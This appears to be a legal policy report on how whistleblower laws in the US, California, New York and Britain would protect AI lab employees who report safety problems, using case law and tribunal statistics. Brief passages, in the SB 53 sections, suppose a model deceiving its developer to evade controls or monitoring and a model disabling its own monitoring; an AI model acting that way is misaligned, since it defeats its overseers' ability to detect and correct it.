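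### Walter Tamosaitis and the Energy Department's contractors

One of the best-known nuclear claims came from Hanford, a former weapons site in Washington state where leaking underground tanks hold millions of gallons of radioactive sludge. Walter Tamosaitis led 100 scientists and engineers designing a way to immobilise the sludge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hanford nuclear weapons site whistle-blower wins $4.1-million settlement* (2015). He refused to sign off on the sludge-mixing work because he was unhappy with the results, according to Global Construction Review's *'Vindicated' nuclear whistleblower wins $4.1m settlement from URS*. An AI lab employee who refused to approve a model's safety tests would be doing much the same.

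His employer, the engineering firm URS, removed him from the project in July 2010. He had no meaningful work for 15 months, his lawyer said in ExchangeMonitor's *Hanford Whistleblower Agrees to $4.1 Million Settlement* (2015). The company put him in a basement room with cardboard boxes and plywood for furniture. Meanwhile, he persuaded federal officials that the $13 billion plant had major design and construction flaws, and work on it stopped in 2012, according to ENR's *AECOM-URS Settles DOE Site Whistleblower Suit in $4 Million Pact* (2015). URS still laid him off in 2013.

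Tamosaitis filed a complaint under the Energy Reorganization Act and then sued in federal court. A judge dismissed his case, but an appeals court revived it in November 2014. In August 2015, less than a year before the trial date, he settled for $4.1 million with AECOM, which had bought URS. This was one of the largest known payments to a whistleblower in the department's nuclear clean-up, according to the Press Herald's *Nuclear waste plant whistleblower wins settlement of $4.1 million* (2015). AECOM admitted no wrongdoing, according to Type Investigations' *Hanford Whistleblower Vindicated, Receives $4.1 Million Settlement* (2015). Tamosaitis, whose warnings had stopped work on a $13 billion plant, spent five years in litigation and never got a ruling that URS had retaliated.

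The Energy Department had done little to deter contractors from retaliating against whistleblowers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, analysed 87 of the department's whistleblower case files and interviewed officials at its headquarters and ten of its largest sites. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2016) reports that the department had issued two violation notices for unlawful retaliation in 20 years. In 2013 the department decided that it had no authority to enforce a key part of its ban on retaliation over nuclear safety, though it had enforced that part before. It amended its rules in January 2017 to restore that authority.

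Contractors also assessed whether their own staff felt free to speak up. Only about 5% of employees responded to some of these surveys, and some contractor officials told GAO that employees worried about their anonymity. An AI lab that surveyed its own staff could easily have the same problems. When workers complained directly to the department, it often referred the complaint to the contractor, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear weapons contractors repeatedly stifle whistleblowers, auditors say*.

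Contractor employees could also bring a retaliation claim through the department's own programme, but they had to file motions and argue before an administrative judge, which is hard without a lawyer. In one case GAO examined, the department dismissed a complaint as too vague. The employee gave more detail on appeal but lost again because the department treated it as a recharacterisation of events.

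Sandra Black had managed the employee concerns programme for the contractor at Savannah River, another nuclear site. She said at a press conference that she had suffered retaliation for cooperating with GAO's auditors (POGO's *GAO Report Confirms DOE Has Failed to Protect Whistleblowers*).

### What counts as a substantial and specific danger

Federal employees have broader protection on paper. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, serious waste and abuse of authority. It also covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even when no rule has been broken, and such a warning is a true equivalent of report C.

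The leading case on the meaning of that phrase concerns Teresa Chambers, who was chief of the US Park Police, which patrols parks, monuments and parkways around Washington. In late 2003 she told a *Washington Post* reporter and a congressional aide that she had too few officers to keep the public safe. The Interior Department dismissed her in July 2004 on six charges, several of which concerned those conversations.

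Chambers appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears federal employees' cases against their agencies. The Board held that she had only expressed a "policy disagreement over which reasonable minds might differ". In *Chambers v. Department of Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit, an appeals court that reviews the Board's decisions, quoted that phrase and rejected the Board's reasoning. A warning about a danger can qualify for protection even if the danger results from a policy that reasonable people would defend. That would matter at an AI lab, where reasonable people usually disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release.

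In *Chambers v. Department of Interior* (2010), the Federal Circuit applied the three factors it had set out when the case was before it in 2008: how likely the harm is, how soon it may occur, and how bad it would be. The first two determine whether the danger is specific, and the third determines whether it is substantial.

One of Chambers's statements qualified as a disclosure of danger. She had said that traffic accidents had increased on a parkway that often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The harm was serious and had already happened, and she had identified its cause. She had also said that she had asked for $8 million more for the next year's budget. She argued that this was part of the same warning, since the lack of money caused the lack of officers, but the court held that a budget figure disclosed no danger.

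The Interior Department had combined the parkway statement with two others in a single charge. The court threw out the whole charge because the department could not discipline her for a protected statement, and it sent the case back for the Board to decide whether the three remaining charges justified dismissal. In January 2011, more than six years after the department fired her, the Board ordered it to reinstate her.

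Reports of harm that has not happened yet are the hardest to judge. The court said that a danger should not count if it could cause harm only "under speculative or improbable conditions", but a worker does not have to wait for an accident. The court cited the case of an employee of the agency that transports nuclear weapons, who objected to a proposal to put people without the right training in charge of safety. She described the risks in enough detail for the Board to hear her case. The court also cited the case of a body armour designer who reported that real mines were far more powerful than those the army had told him to design for. The Board ruled that his report was protected.

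The armour designer's case is probably the best precedent for the biological-weapons version of report C, because in both the harm depends on someone else's act. An enemy has to lay the mines, and somebody has to misuse the model to help cause an epidemic. An employee who reported that a model due for release next week had given testers a workable method for making a biological weapon would have a fair argument under this standard. Her report would be stronger if it described the test, the result and the release date. A colleague who warned that the lab's models might escape human control within a decade would probably fail, because he could not show that the harm was likely or near.

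This is a weakness when the standard is applied to AI. A 1% chance of an epidemic that kills a million people is far worse than a rise in traffic accidents on one road. Yet the cases the court reviewed had depended on whether the harm had already occurred or was likely in the foreseeable future. Severity is only one of the standard's factors, and nothing in *Chambers* indicates how far an enormous harm can make up for a low probability. Some of the gravest warnings from AI labs are likely to be about enormous harms with a low probability.

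### How federal employees' claims end

A federal employee who believes an agency has retaliated can complain to the Office of Special Counsel (OSC), which investigates and can press the agency to reverse the punishment. In fiscal 2025, OSC received more than 6,570 complaints of prohibited personnel practices, including many that did not involve whistleblowing, and obtained nearly 400 favourable outcomes. If OSC does not seek a remedy, the employee can take the retaliation claim to the Board. An employee who faces dismissal, demotion or a long suspension can appeal directly to the Board and raise retaliation as a defence.

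The table combines the Board's figures for fiscal 2024, from MSPB (2025), and fiscal 2025, from the following year's MSPB report. It covers appeals in which the employee claimed retaliation for a whistleblowing disclosure, except for 255 that judges closed while allowing the employee to file again.

| Outcome before the Board's judges, fiscal 2024–2025 | Appeals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed without a decision on the merits | 514 | 43.6% |
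| Settled | 287 | 24.3% |
| Withdrawn | 97 | 8.2% |
| Decided on the merits, retaliation found | 11 | 0.9% |
| Decided on the merits, no finding of retaliation | 270 | 22.9% |
| Total | 1,179 | |

Employees won 3.9% of the appeals that judges decided on the merits and 0.9% of all appeals in the table. About a quarter settled. The pattern is very similar to OSHA's, although OSHA and the Board have different procedures and deal with different employers. The Board's figures miss some good results for employees. OSC may already have settled the strongest claims, and an employee can get a dismissal overturned on other grounds even if the judge finds no retaliation.

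The reasons employees lost are more informative than the win rate. Of the 281 appeals decided on the merits, the judge found no protected disclosure in 77 and found that the disclosure had not contributed to the punishment in 49. In another 113, the employee proved both, but the agency showed by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. Only 11 employees defeated that defence, so it succeeded in 91% of the cases in which it decided the outcome. When OSHA investigated the early Sarbanes-Oxley complaints, employers met the same burden in 24 of 37 cases.

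A rate of 91% is very high for a standard that is supposed to be hard to meet. Agencies may settle the cases in which their evidence is weak and fight only the ones they expect to win, or judges may accept weaker proof than the words "clear and convincing" suggest. The Board's tables cannot show which explanation is right. Either way, adding new subjects to the list of protected disclosures would not help an employee who loses at this last step.

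Either side can ask the Board's members in Washington to review a judge's decision. In fiscal 2024, the members ruled on 617 of these requests in whistleblower cases. They left the judge's decision in place in 428 and sent 150 back for more work, which often means another long wait.

The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) needs at least two members to decide a petition, and for five years, from 2017 to 2022, it had too few. By the time it regained a quorum in March 2022, 3,793 cases were waiting. It had cut these to 226 by September 2024, but it lost its quorum again from April 10 to October 27, 2025. Mass dismissals of newly hired federal workers helped bring in more than 20,000 appeals between February and September 2025, about four times the usual number for a whole year, according to MSPB's *FY 2025 Agency Financial Report*.

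An employee who loses before the Board can appeal to the Federal Circuit. If the appeal succeeds, the court often only sends the case back to the Board, as it did for Chambers in both 2008 and 2010.

### The Veterans Affairs employee who criticised an AI tool

The same thing happened in a 2026 case, the closest any federal employee's case has come to a dispute over AI testing. In October 2020 a technologist joined the Department of Veterans Affairs on a government fellowship to help it decide disability claims faster. The department was using an AI tool that was supposed to save three to five days per decision and $1.5 million in labour costs.

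*Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026) describes the fellow's tests of the AI tool. In March 2021, he told his supervisor that the tool made wrong predictions and that his data did not support the claimed savings. He then analysed 716,000 claims and found that the tool slowed decisions by five days on average, and by nine weeks in complicated cases. The department approved his blog post describing the problems but later put the tool back into use in a new version with the same underlying model.

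The fellow took his concerns to the chief technology officer in May. In July the department withdrew the tool because it probably did not shorten waiting times. The chief technology officer had recommended ending the fellow's contract the day before. The department, which had rated the fellow's performance "Fully Successful", removed him on July 7, 2021.

The Board dismissed his appeal without considering the merits. On September 22, 2026, the Federal Circuit reversed the dismissal because he had made detailed and well-supported allegations of gross mismanagement. The court did not apply the danger standard. An employee claiming gross mismanagement must allege an error so serious that reasonable people could not debate it, a requirement the court had refused to apply to Chambers's safety warnings. The fellow met it at this early stage because he had measured the tool's effects on a very large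 number of real claims.

The court has not decided whether the department retaliated against him. More than five years after losing his job, he has won the right to have the Board consider his claim. A lab researcher with equally good data would not have this particular claim, because the law on gross mismanagement applies to the government. It is generally legal for a private company to mismanage its products.

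### How far a broader law would help at an AI lab

The laws protecting nuclear workers and federal employees cover more kinds of complaints than Sarbanes-Oxley does, but neither group wins often. The broader coverage does let people bring claims that would otherwise fail at the start. Nielsen's complaint about fire safety failed under Sarbanes-Oxley, while Tamosaitis could use his complaint about sludge to get a company to negotiate. Roughly a quarter of nuclear workers' complaints and federal whistleblowers' appeals settle, and a lab employee with no legal claim has much less to bargain with.

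Congress could not give AI lab employees the same protection by copying the nuclear law's wording. A warning about a reactor usually counts as a report of a possible breach because the NRC has written so many safety rules. AI labs do not need a federal licence to build or release a model, so a similar ban on retaliation for reporting breaches would leave most of report C unprotected. The "substantial and specific danger" wording, which a federal AI bill has borrowed, avoids this problem because it does not require a breach.

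AI labs have no licensing regulator, which also affects what happens after an employee reports a danger. The NRC can inspect a plant, order repairs and penalise an operator that retaliates, so the operator has a reason to treat the worker well even if the worker never sues. But having such powers is not enough. The Energy Department used its powers against retaliating contractors only twice in two decades.

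Federal employees have another advantage that no whistleblower law would give lab staff. Once they have tenure, they can appeal a dismissal, and the agency must prove its charges. Tenure typically takes a year of continuous service, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Merit Systems Protection Board 101*. MSPB's *Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026) shows that, excluding appeals against the agency that runs federal pensions, judges decided 518 appeals on the merits and reversed or softened the agency's action in 64, or 12%. In the same year they found retaliation for whistleblowing in six of 175 appeals, or 3%. The two groups of appeals overlap and differ in other ways, but a tenured employee's best hope of keeping the job may well be to contest the charges.

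New federal employees mostly lack that option. In fiscal 2025, judges closed 3,535 appeals by fired probationary employees. They dismissed 3,498, and the other 37 settled. Most staff at American AI labs work under similar terms however long they stay, because a private employer can usually fire them without giving a reason. A researcher fired after ten years at a lab would still have to prove that her report was the cause.

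## State-law claims and California's rules for AI developers

Whistleblowers who sue under state law also tend to lose, most often because they cannot prove that their report caused the punishment. State law still matters more to many AI lab employees than the federal statutes, because most of the leading labs are headquartered in California. The state's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers reports about violations of any law and applies whether or not the company is publicly traded. One of the first retaliation suits by an AI company's staff, against xAI, relies on California law. In January 2026 the state added a second law, SB 53, for people who work on the risks of the largest AI models.

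### How state courts decide whistleblower claims

Modesitt (2013), in *Why Whistleblowers Lose*, tested whether whistleblowers did better in state courts than they had under Sarbanes-Oxley. She expected them to, because state laws are more general and the press had been portraying whistleblowers favourably. She searched a commercial database for opinions from the first three months of 2012 and found 34 in which a state court ruled on the substance of a whistleblower's claim. Appeals courts wrote 28 of them, but those opinions also recorded what had happened at trial level.

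| Result at trial level | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Employer won on a motion to dismiss | 5 | 15% |
| Employer won on summary judgment | 17 | 50% |
| Employer won at a trial or hearing | 4 | 12% |
| Employee won at a trial or hearing | 3 | 9% |
| Judge let the claim continue, final result unknown | 5 | 15% |

Half of the employees lost on summary judgment, in which a judge ends the case without a trial because no reasonable jury could find for the other side. Employees won 9% of all the cases, but three of the seven (43%) that reached a trial or hearing. Modesitt counted claims under whistleblower statutes together with claims that a firing violated public policy, so her study has no separate win rate for each.

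The sample is small, and the way she gathered it probably makes employees look less successful than they are. An employee who loses on summary judgment can appeal, which produces an opinion for the database. An employer who loses the same motion usually has to go to trial or settle, and a settlement produces no opinion. For comparison, plaintiffs won 15% of federal job-discrimination suits that did not settle, but that figure comes from court records rather than published opinions.

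Employees in Modesitt's cases lost for different reasons than those in Moberly's study of Sarbanes-Oxley claims. Missed deadlines and gaps in coverage, which defeated most claims before Labor Department judges in Moberly's study, were much rarer. Causation was the main issue in 15 of the 34 cases, and trial judges ruled against the employee on it in 13 of those, all on summary judgment. Yet the employees' 9% win rate was close to the 6.5% that Moberly found before Labor Department judges.

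Modesitt suspected, without direct evidence, that judges dislike second-guessing personnel decisions and perhaps dislike whistleblowers. The similar win rates could also mean that many claims are weak on the facts. Weak claims that fail early under a narrow law because it doesn't cover them would then fail later under a broad law for lack of proof.

She had better evidence that some judges were too quick to end cases. In six of the 13 causation losses, she thought the judge had decided facts that should have gone to a jury. One Michigan employee lost his job at a medical clinic shortly after he questioned whether its billing complied with federal law. The clinic had given him 24 hours' notice of a psychiatric examination by a doctor it had chosen, and said he had failed to attend. He argued that the examination was part of the retaliation. The appeals court held that the timing of the dismissal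 was not enough to prove causation and did not discuss his evidence about the examination.

Another Michigan employee had complained about patient safety and false time cards. The court ruled against him partly because his supervisor seemed tired of his complaining in general rather than angry about those two subjects. A lab researcher who has raised a dozen concerns, some of them trivial, could face the same argument. Other losses look fair. A California waste company fired a man and called the police after he made remarks suggesting that he might use a gun at work.

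A few courts also read the law narrowly. A medical centre employee in Illinois complained that her employer was not complying with the law, and an appeals court rejected her retaliation claim because compliance was part of her job. An Idaho court rejected that reasoning. Under the Illinois rule, AI lab employees whose job is to find dangers would have the least protection when they reported one.

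Whistleblowers who reach a jury have done fairly well, at least in California. Modesitt cites David Oppenheimer's 2003 study of California verdicts, in which juries found for whistleblowers in 63% of cases and for discrimination plaintiffs in 50%, though the gap was not statistically significant. Seven of Modesitt's own 34 cases came from California. An employee won one before a jury, and employers won the other six in the trial courts, but appeals courts reversed two of those six.

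### Section 1102.5 and Lawson v. PPG

Section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports information to a government agency, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe the information shows a violation of the law. The statute applies even if reporting is part of the employee's job, so the Illinois rule does not apply. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that the statute also protects people who report a violation to someone who already knows about it. This situation is likely to be common at a lab, because the manager who hears about a skipped test may have decided to skip it.

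For years, many California judges decided these claims with the *McDonnell Douglas* test, which has three steps and comes from discrimination law. The employee first shows some link between the report and the punishment. The employer then gives a legitimate reason for the punishment, and the employee must prove that this reason is a pretext. Nearly all the courts in Modesitt's sample used this test or a similar one.

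In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), which is unrelated to the mutual-fund case *Lawson v. FMR*, the California Supreme Court ended the use of other tests for section 1102.5 claims. It held that judges must use the contributing-factor test that legislators had written into the next section of the Labor Code, which puts the same heavy burden of proof on the employer as Sarbanes-Oxley does.

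An engineer who missed two deadlines, reported a fraud and lost her job a month later would struggle to prove that the deadlines were a pretext, because they were a real reason for firing her. California has not required her to prove this since 2022. The change should also let more cases reach trial, where the employees in Modesitt's study did best. Modesitt notes that most state whistleblower statutes do not hold employers to such a high standard, so her results probably understate a California employee's chances of winning today.

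Timing may also help an employee's case. A separate provision, section 98.6, creates a presumption of retaliation when an employer acts within 90 days of certain protected conduct, and allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*. The text in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) extends section 98.6 to conduct covered by the chapter that contains section 1102.5. An employee fired six weeks after reporting a violation could therefore argue that the company has to disprove retaliation from the start, whereas similar timing carried almost no weight in the Michigan clinic case.

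An employee has a year to complain to California's Labor Commissioner, compared with 180 days for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint to OSHA, and can sue instead. LegiPlex's *California 2019-2020 Regular Session* shows that a 2020 bill, AB 1947, set the one-year deadline and let courts award legal fees to employees who win.

### Complaints to the Labor Commissioner

The California Labor Commissioner's Office enforces about 50 retaliation laws, including section 1102.5, and must report the results to legislators each year. The table draws on its *2019 Retaliation Complaint Report*, *2020 Retaliation Complaint Report* and *2021 Retaliation Complaint Report*.

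| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 6,515 | 5,334 | 6,063 |
| Complaints accepted for investigation | 2,336 | 1,897 | 2,067 |
| Decisions | 542 | 474 | 237 |
| Dismissals | 482 | 428 | 228 |
| Findings for the employee | 60 (11.1%) | 46 (9.7%) | 9 (3.8%) |
| Settlements before a decision | 478 | 382 | 414 |
| Average settlement | $8,823 | $5,659 | $7,893 |
| Unassigned or backlogged cases | 732 | 2,822 | 3,378 |

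The 2021 figures are the newest. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Bureau of Field Enforcement Report* page listed no later documents when the department revised it in June 2026.

Over the three years, the Commissioner found for the employee in 115 of 1,253 decisions, or 9.2%. That is well above the 1.9% for Sarbanes-Oxley complaints that OSHA either upheld or dismissed. The sharp drop in 2021 is partly because the office had begun to issue citations, a faster kind of order that it counts separately. It issued citations on 12 complaints that year. With those included, employees won 21 of 249, or 8.4%.

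The 9.2% also includes cases that have little in common with a lab employee's. Threats to report workers to the immigration authorities led to 32 of the 115 findings. Such threats can be unusually easy to prove. One employer who was asked for unpaid wages wrote a letter saying that his brother ran immigration enforcement for the Bay Area and that he would turn the worker in. He admitted writing it and settled for $10,000. Without the immigration cases, about 7% of decisions favoured employees.

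The office does not break down its decisions or settlements by statute, so the outcomes of section 1102.5 claims can't be separated from the rest. The cases it accepted in 2021 included 1,450 allegations under section 1102.5 and 1,897 under section 98.6, which mostly protects people who claim unpaid wages or assert other rights under the Labor Code. One complaint can contain both kinds of allegation. About a quarter of the section 1102.5 allegations that year concerned COVID-19.

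Settlements were far more common than findings for the employee, as they are at OSHA. The 1,274 settlements equal about a fifth of the 6,251 cases the office closed in those years. They averaged about $7,600, which an engineer on $300,000 a year earns in less than ten days. The amounts reflect the low pay of many people who use the office, and a lab would probably have to offer its staff much more.

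By the time of each annual report, employers had complied with only three of the 115 orders in employees' favor and settled 16 other cases. Most of the rest were waiting for the office's lawyers to sue. The orders from those three years awarded an average of about $40,000 per employee in lost wages, interest, penalties and other damages.

Many people also waited a long time for a decision. Of the 237 decisions in 2021, 57 concerned complaints from 2018 or earlier, and one complaint was from 2013. Five of the nine employees who won that year had waited more than two years. The delays probably continued, because 41.5% of posts across the California Labor Commissioner's Office were vacant in June 2023, according to its *Report Pursuant to AB 102*. The office's backlog of wage claims, which other staff handle, had grown from 22,000 to 47,000 in five years, according to the Los Angeles Times'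 *State audit finds major backlog of wage theft claims in California* (2024).

A lab employee who can afford a lawyer would therefore usually do better to go straight to court. The main exception may be someone who has signed an arbitration agreement. In 2021 a California appeals court held that such an agreement does not stop the Commissioner from investigating a retaliation complaint or suing the employer over it.

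### Who can use SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires AI developers to publish information about the most serious risks of their models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law applies to "frontier developers", which have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The leading labs almost certainly meet both tests.

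Its whistleblower provisions protect far fewer people than section 1102.5 does. They apply only to a "covered employee", which the text on FindLaw defines as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), alters them or steals them, and this causes injury, death or property damage
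- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes injury or death
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

California's rules clearly cover a researcher who tests whether models can help with biological weapons, and most likely cover a security engineer who guards the weights. They probably don't cover a product engineer who happens to see the test results, or a contractor. According to LawAI, an earlier draft would have protected contractors too.

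SB 53 protects employees only if their job includes managing these risks, while the Illinois court denied protection to the medical centre employee because compliance was her job. Neither rule makes much sense if the aim is to learn about dangers early. Safety staff are the most likely to find a problem, but a company that wanted to hide it could limit which of them saw the evidence, leaving other employees to report it.

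### What a covered employee can report

A covered employee is protected when reporting that the developer has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report, so an honest and sensible mistake does not remove the protection.

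A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A lab could argue that this exclusion applies because its model only repeats what is in textbooks.

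SB 53's wording closely resembles the "substantial and specific danger" standard for federal employees, so a California court might look to *Chambers* for guidance and ask how likely the harm was and how soon it might happen. But SB 53 defines the risk by the size of the possible harm and requires only that it be foreseeable and material. An employee who warns of a small chance of an enormous disaster therefore has a better argument under SB 53 than under the federal cases, though she would still have to show that the danger was specific.

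SB 53 also protects employees only when they report to certain recipients. The text of section 1107.1 on FindLaw lists the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. It does not list journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, even though developers must report critical safety incidents to that office. An employee who told the office about an incident that her lab had illegally hidden could still rely on section 1102.5. If she warned the office about a danger that broke no law, neither statute would clearly protect her, but SB 53 would protect the same warning to the Attorney General.

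Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a way to report these problems anonymously within the company. The company must send the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation, and must share reports at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the Act with protecting internal reports and making employers tell staff about their rights. Anonymity may protect employees less at a lab than at a large bank, because only a handful of people may have seen a given test result.

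### What happens if the developer retaliates

The burden of proof is the same as under section 1102.5 after *Lawson*, and a court can order a losing developer to pay the employee's legal fees.

The most unusual remedy is a fast one, a temporary order against the developer that an employee can request from a judge. The judge should grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law, and must also consider whether the retaliation would frighten colleagues into silence. The order stays in force while the developer appeals. Trevor Murray waited fourteen years for a settlement, so an order in the first few months could help a lab employee more than a larger award much later. It might put a safety tester back in her job before the lab released the model she was worried about.

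The whistleblower provisions mention attorney's fees and court orders but do not list back pay or other damages. They also allow the employee to use every other remedy in California law. A careful lawyer would therefore probably add a claim under section 1102.5 and a public-policy claim like the one that preserved most of Sanford Wadler's award against Bio-Rad.

There are no official figures yet on how often people have used SB 53. The Attorney General must publish an anonymised summary of covered employees' reports every year from January 1, 2027, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. The summary will cover only reports the Attorney General has reviewed, so it may reveal little about internal reports or retaliation.

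### How SB 53 strengthens section 1102.5

SB 53 may help more people through the duties it places on developers than through its own whistleblower provisions. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a breach of any law, which now includes those duties. The Act expressly allows employees outside its narrow definition of a covered employee to use section 1102.5 to report breaches of it.

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. They must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

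Large developers must also publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and they must follow it, so a company's own promise can become a legal duty. Suppose a lab's framework commits it to outside testing before it releases any model that might help someone make a biological weapon. If the lab releases such a model without that testing, even a product engineer can report a violation of state law. But labs write their own frameworks, and they have a reason to keep the wording vague, because a promise only to "consider appropriate safeguards" gives employees much less to report.

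### The three reports in California and New York

New York's general statute, section 740 of its Labor Law, covers more kinds of danger than California's laws do. Since 2022 it has protected employees who reasonably believe that their employer is breaking the law or that its conduct poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It covers employees in every industry and sets no minimum number of deaths. Employees usually have to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before going to a public body, but there are exceptions, including one for imminent and serious danger. Retaliation may be harder to prove in New York because the statute lacks California's contributing-factor test.

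The table shows which reports each law would protect if the employee reported to a permitted recipient.

| Report | Section 1102.5 (any California employee) | SB 53 (covered employees only) | New York's section 740 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: lab lies to investors about its safety tests | Yes | If the lie concerns catastrophic risk or the lab's framework | Yes |
| B: lab hides a critical safety incident | Yes | Yes | Yes |
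| C: model gives expert help with a biological weapon, no law broken | No | Yes, if more than 50 people could be killed or badly hurt | Yes, if the danger is specific enough |
| C: model gives expert help with conventional explosives, no law broken | No | No | Yes, if the danger is specific enough |

California improves most on federal law when an employee tells only her manager that the company is deceiving investors. An OpenAI employee who did this would have no claim under Sarbanes-Oxley or Dodd-Frank, but section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code would protect her. It would also protect her if she reported that the company had given a regulator a false answer, as long as that answer broke any law, whether or not money was involved.

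California now gives its strongest protection to reports like Report B, which mostly fell outside Sarbanes-Oxley, provided that the law required the lab to disclose the incident. If a model disables its own monitoring during a test designed to see whether it would, that is not a critical safety incident, and the lab doesn't have to report it. If the model does the same thing during ordinary work for the company, the lab might have to report it, depending on how much the incident increased the risk of a catastrophe.

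Whether Report C is protected depends on the employee's job. A tester who tells the Attorney General that next week's model gives expert help with a biological weapon has a good claim under SB 53 if the lab fires her. A product engineer fired for sending the same evidence has no good claim unless the release also violates a legal duty, such as the duty to follow the framework. He could try claiming that his firing violated public policy, but the outcome would be uncertain.

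In the explosives case, which is based on an example from LawAI, a model gives very effective instructions for building conventional bombs and using them in attacks, which could contribute to hundreds of deaths. SB 53's list of weapons does not include conventional explosives, so even a safety tester could not use the law's danger provision unless the model was also acting on its own or evading control. The single-incident requirement leaves a similar gap. If a chatbot encouraged suicide and 60 users died over a year, each death would be a separate incident, far below the threshold.

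Employees in New York and Illinois could report either danger without first finding a law that the lab had broken. The Illinois statute requires only a good-faith belief in a substantial and specific danger. Most staff at the leading labs work in California, where an employee reporting the same facts would need to find that the lab had broken a promise in its framework, made a false public statement, or otherwise broken the law.

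## Tribunal claims in Britain and laws across Europe

British law protects warnings of danger to anyone's health or safety, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. A safety tester in Google DeepMind's London office who reported that a model gave expert help with conventional explosives would not need to identify a law that the company had broken. The protection applies in every industry, so it also covers the London staff of American labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic. On paper, British law gives report C more protection than California law does.

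Workers enforce the law in employment tribunals. People often say that only 3% or 4% of whistleblowers win there, while others use the same official table to put the figure at about a quarter.

### What British law protects

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added whistleblower protections to the Employment Rights Act 1996 for England, Scotland and Wales. To be protected, a worker must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of seven things: a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a miscarriage of justice, danger to health or safety, damage to the environment, sexual harassment, or an attempt to conceal any of these. The crime or breach can be under another country's law, so a London employee can report that her lab is breaking California's SB 53.

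Reports A and B fit the categories on crimes and legal obligations. Report C depends on the health and safety category, which includes danger that is "likely" to arise. In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), an appeal tribunal held that "likely" in the legal obligations category means probable, not merely possible. A lab could use that ruling against an employee who warned of a 1% chance of an epidemic. She could answer that the statute requires only that people are likely to be endangered, not that they are likely to be hurt, and that a 1% chance of mass death is already a danger. This argument is weaker under the *Chambers* standard for US federal employees, where the likelihood of the harm itself is a factor.

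The simplest protected route is to tell the employer. A worker can also go to a regulator on an official list of "prescribed persons" if she reasonably believes that the information is substantially true and within the regulator's remit. Technology has no specific prescribed person, according to interviews and earlier research collected in *Understanding the Effectiveness of the Whistleblowing Framework in Great Britain* (2025), a study the government commissioned from the accounting firm Grant Thornton. An employee could report a privacy breach to the data protection regulator, but there is no obvious regulator to tell about a dangerous model. Going to a journalist is protected only under stricter conditions.

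A lab can still be liable if it punishes a former employee for a report made before they left, for example with a bad reference. But the law firm Travers Smith notes that someone who first blows the whistle after leaving does not have the same protection.

### Proving that the report caused the punishment

British law has two tests for whether a worker's report caused the employer's retaliation. If she complains of a detriment, roughly what US law calls an adverse action, the report need only have had a material (more than trivial) influence on the employer. If she claims unfair dismissal, the report must have been the main reason for the dismissal. According to Bird & Bird's *Frontline UK Employment Law Update Edition 41 2025* (2025), employees can currently use both tests for the same dismissal, because the *Osipov* case allows them to treat the dismissal as a detriment too. The law firm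 expected the Supreme Court to decide eventually whether this is right.

The choice of test would matter to the engineer who missed two deadlines, reported a fraud and lost her job. If the company dismissed her mainly for missing the deadlines, her unfair dismissal claim based on whistleblowing fails. But her detriment claim succeeds if the report had a real influence on her manager, even if the company would have dismissed her anyway. The tribunal can reduce her compensation to reflect that possibility. In the United States, an employer avoids liability altogether if it proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

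### From conciliation to a hearing

The worker has traditionally had three months less one day from the punishment to start a claim. She must first contact Acas, a public conciliation service, which tries to arrange a settlement. If that fails, she files a claim online and the employer has 28 days to respond. A judge then holds a preliminary hearing to define the issues and set a timetable for exchanging documents. The tribunal decides the case at a final hearing.

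Many disputes end before the worker files a claim, so they never appear in tribunal statistics. Acas reported that 68% of the conciliation cases it received in the last quarter of 2025, across all kinds of employment dispute, did not go on to a tribunal. Some of those workers had settled and others had given up.

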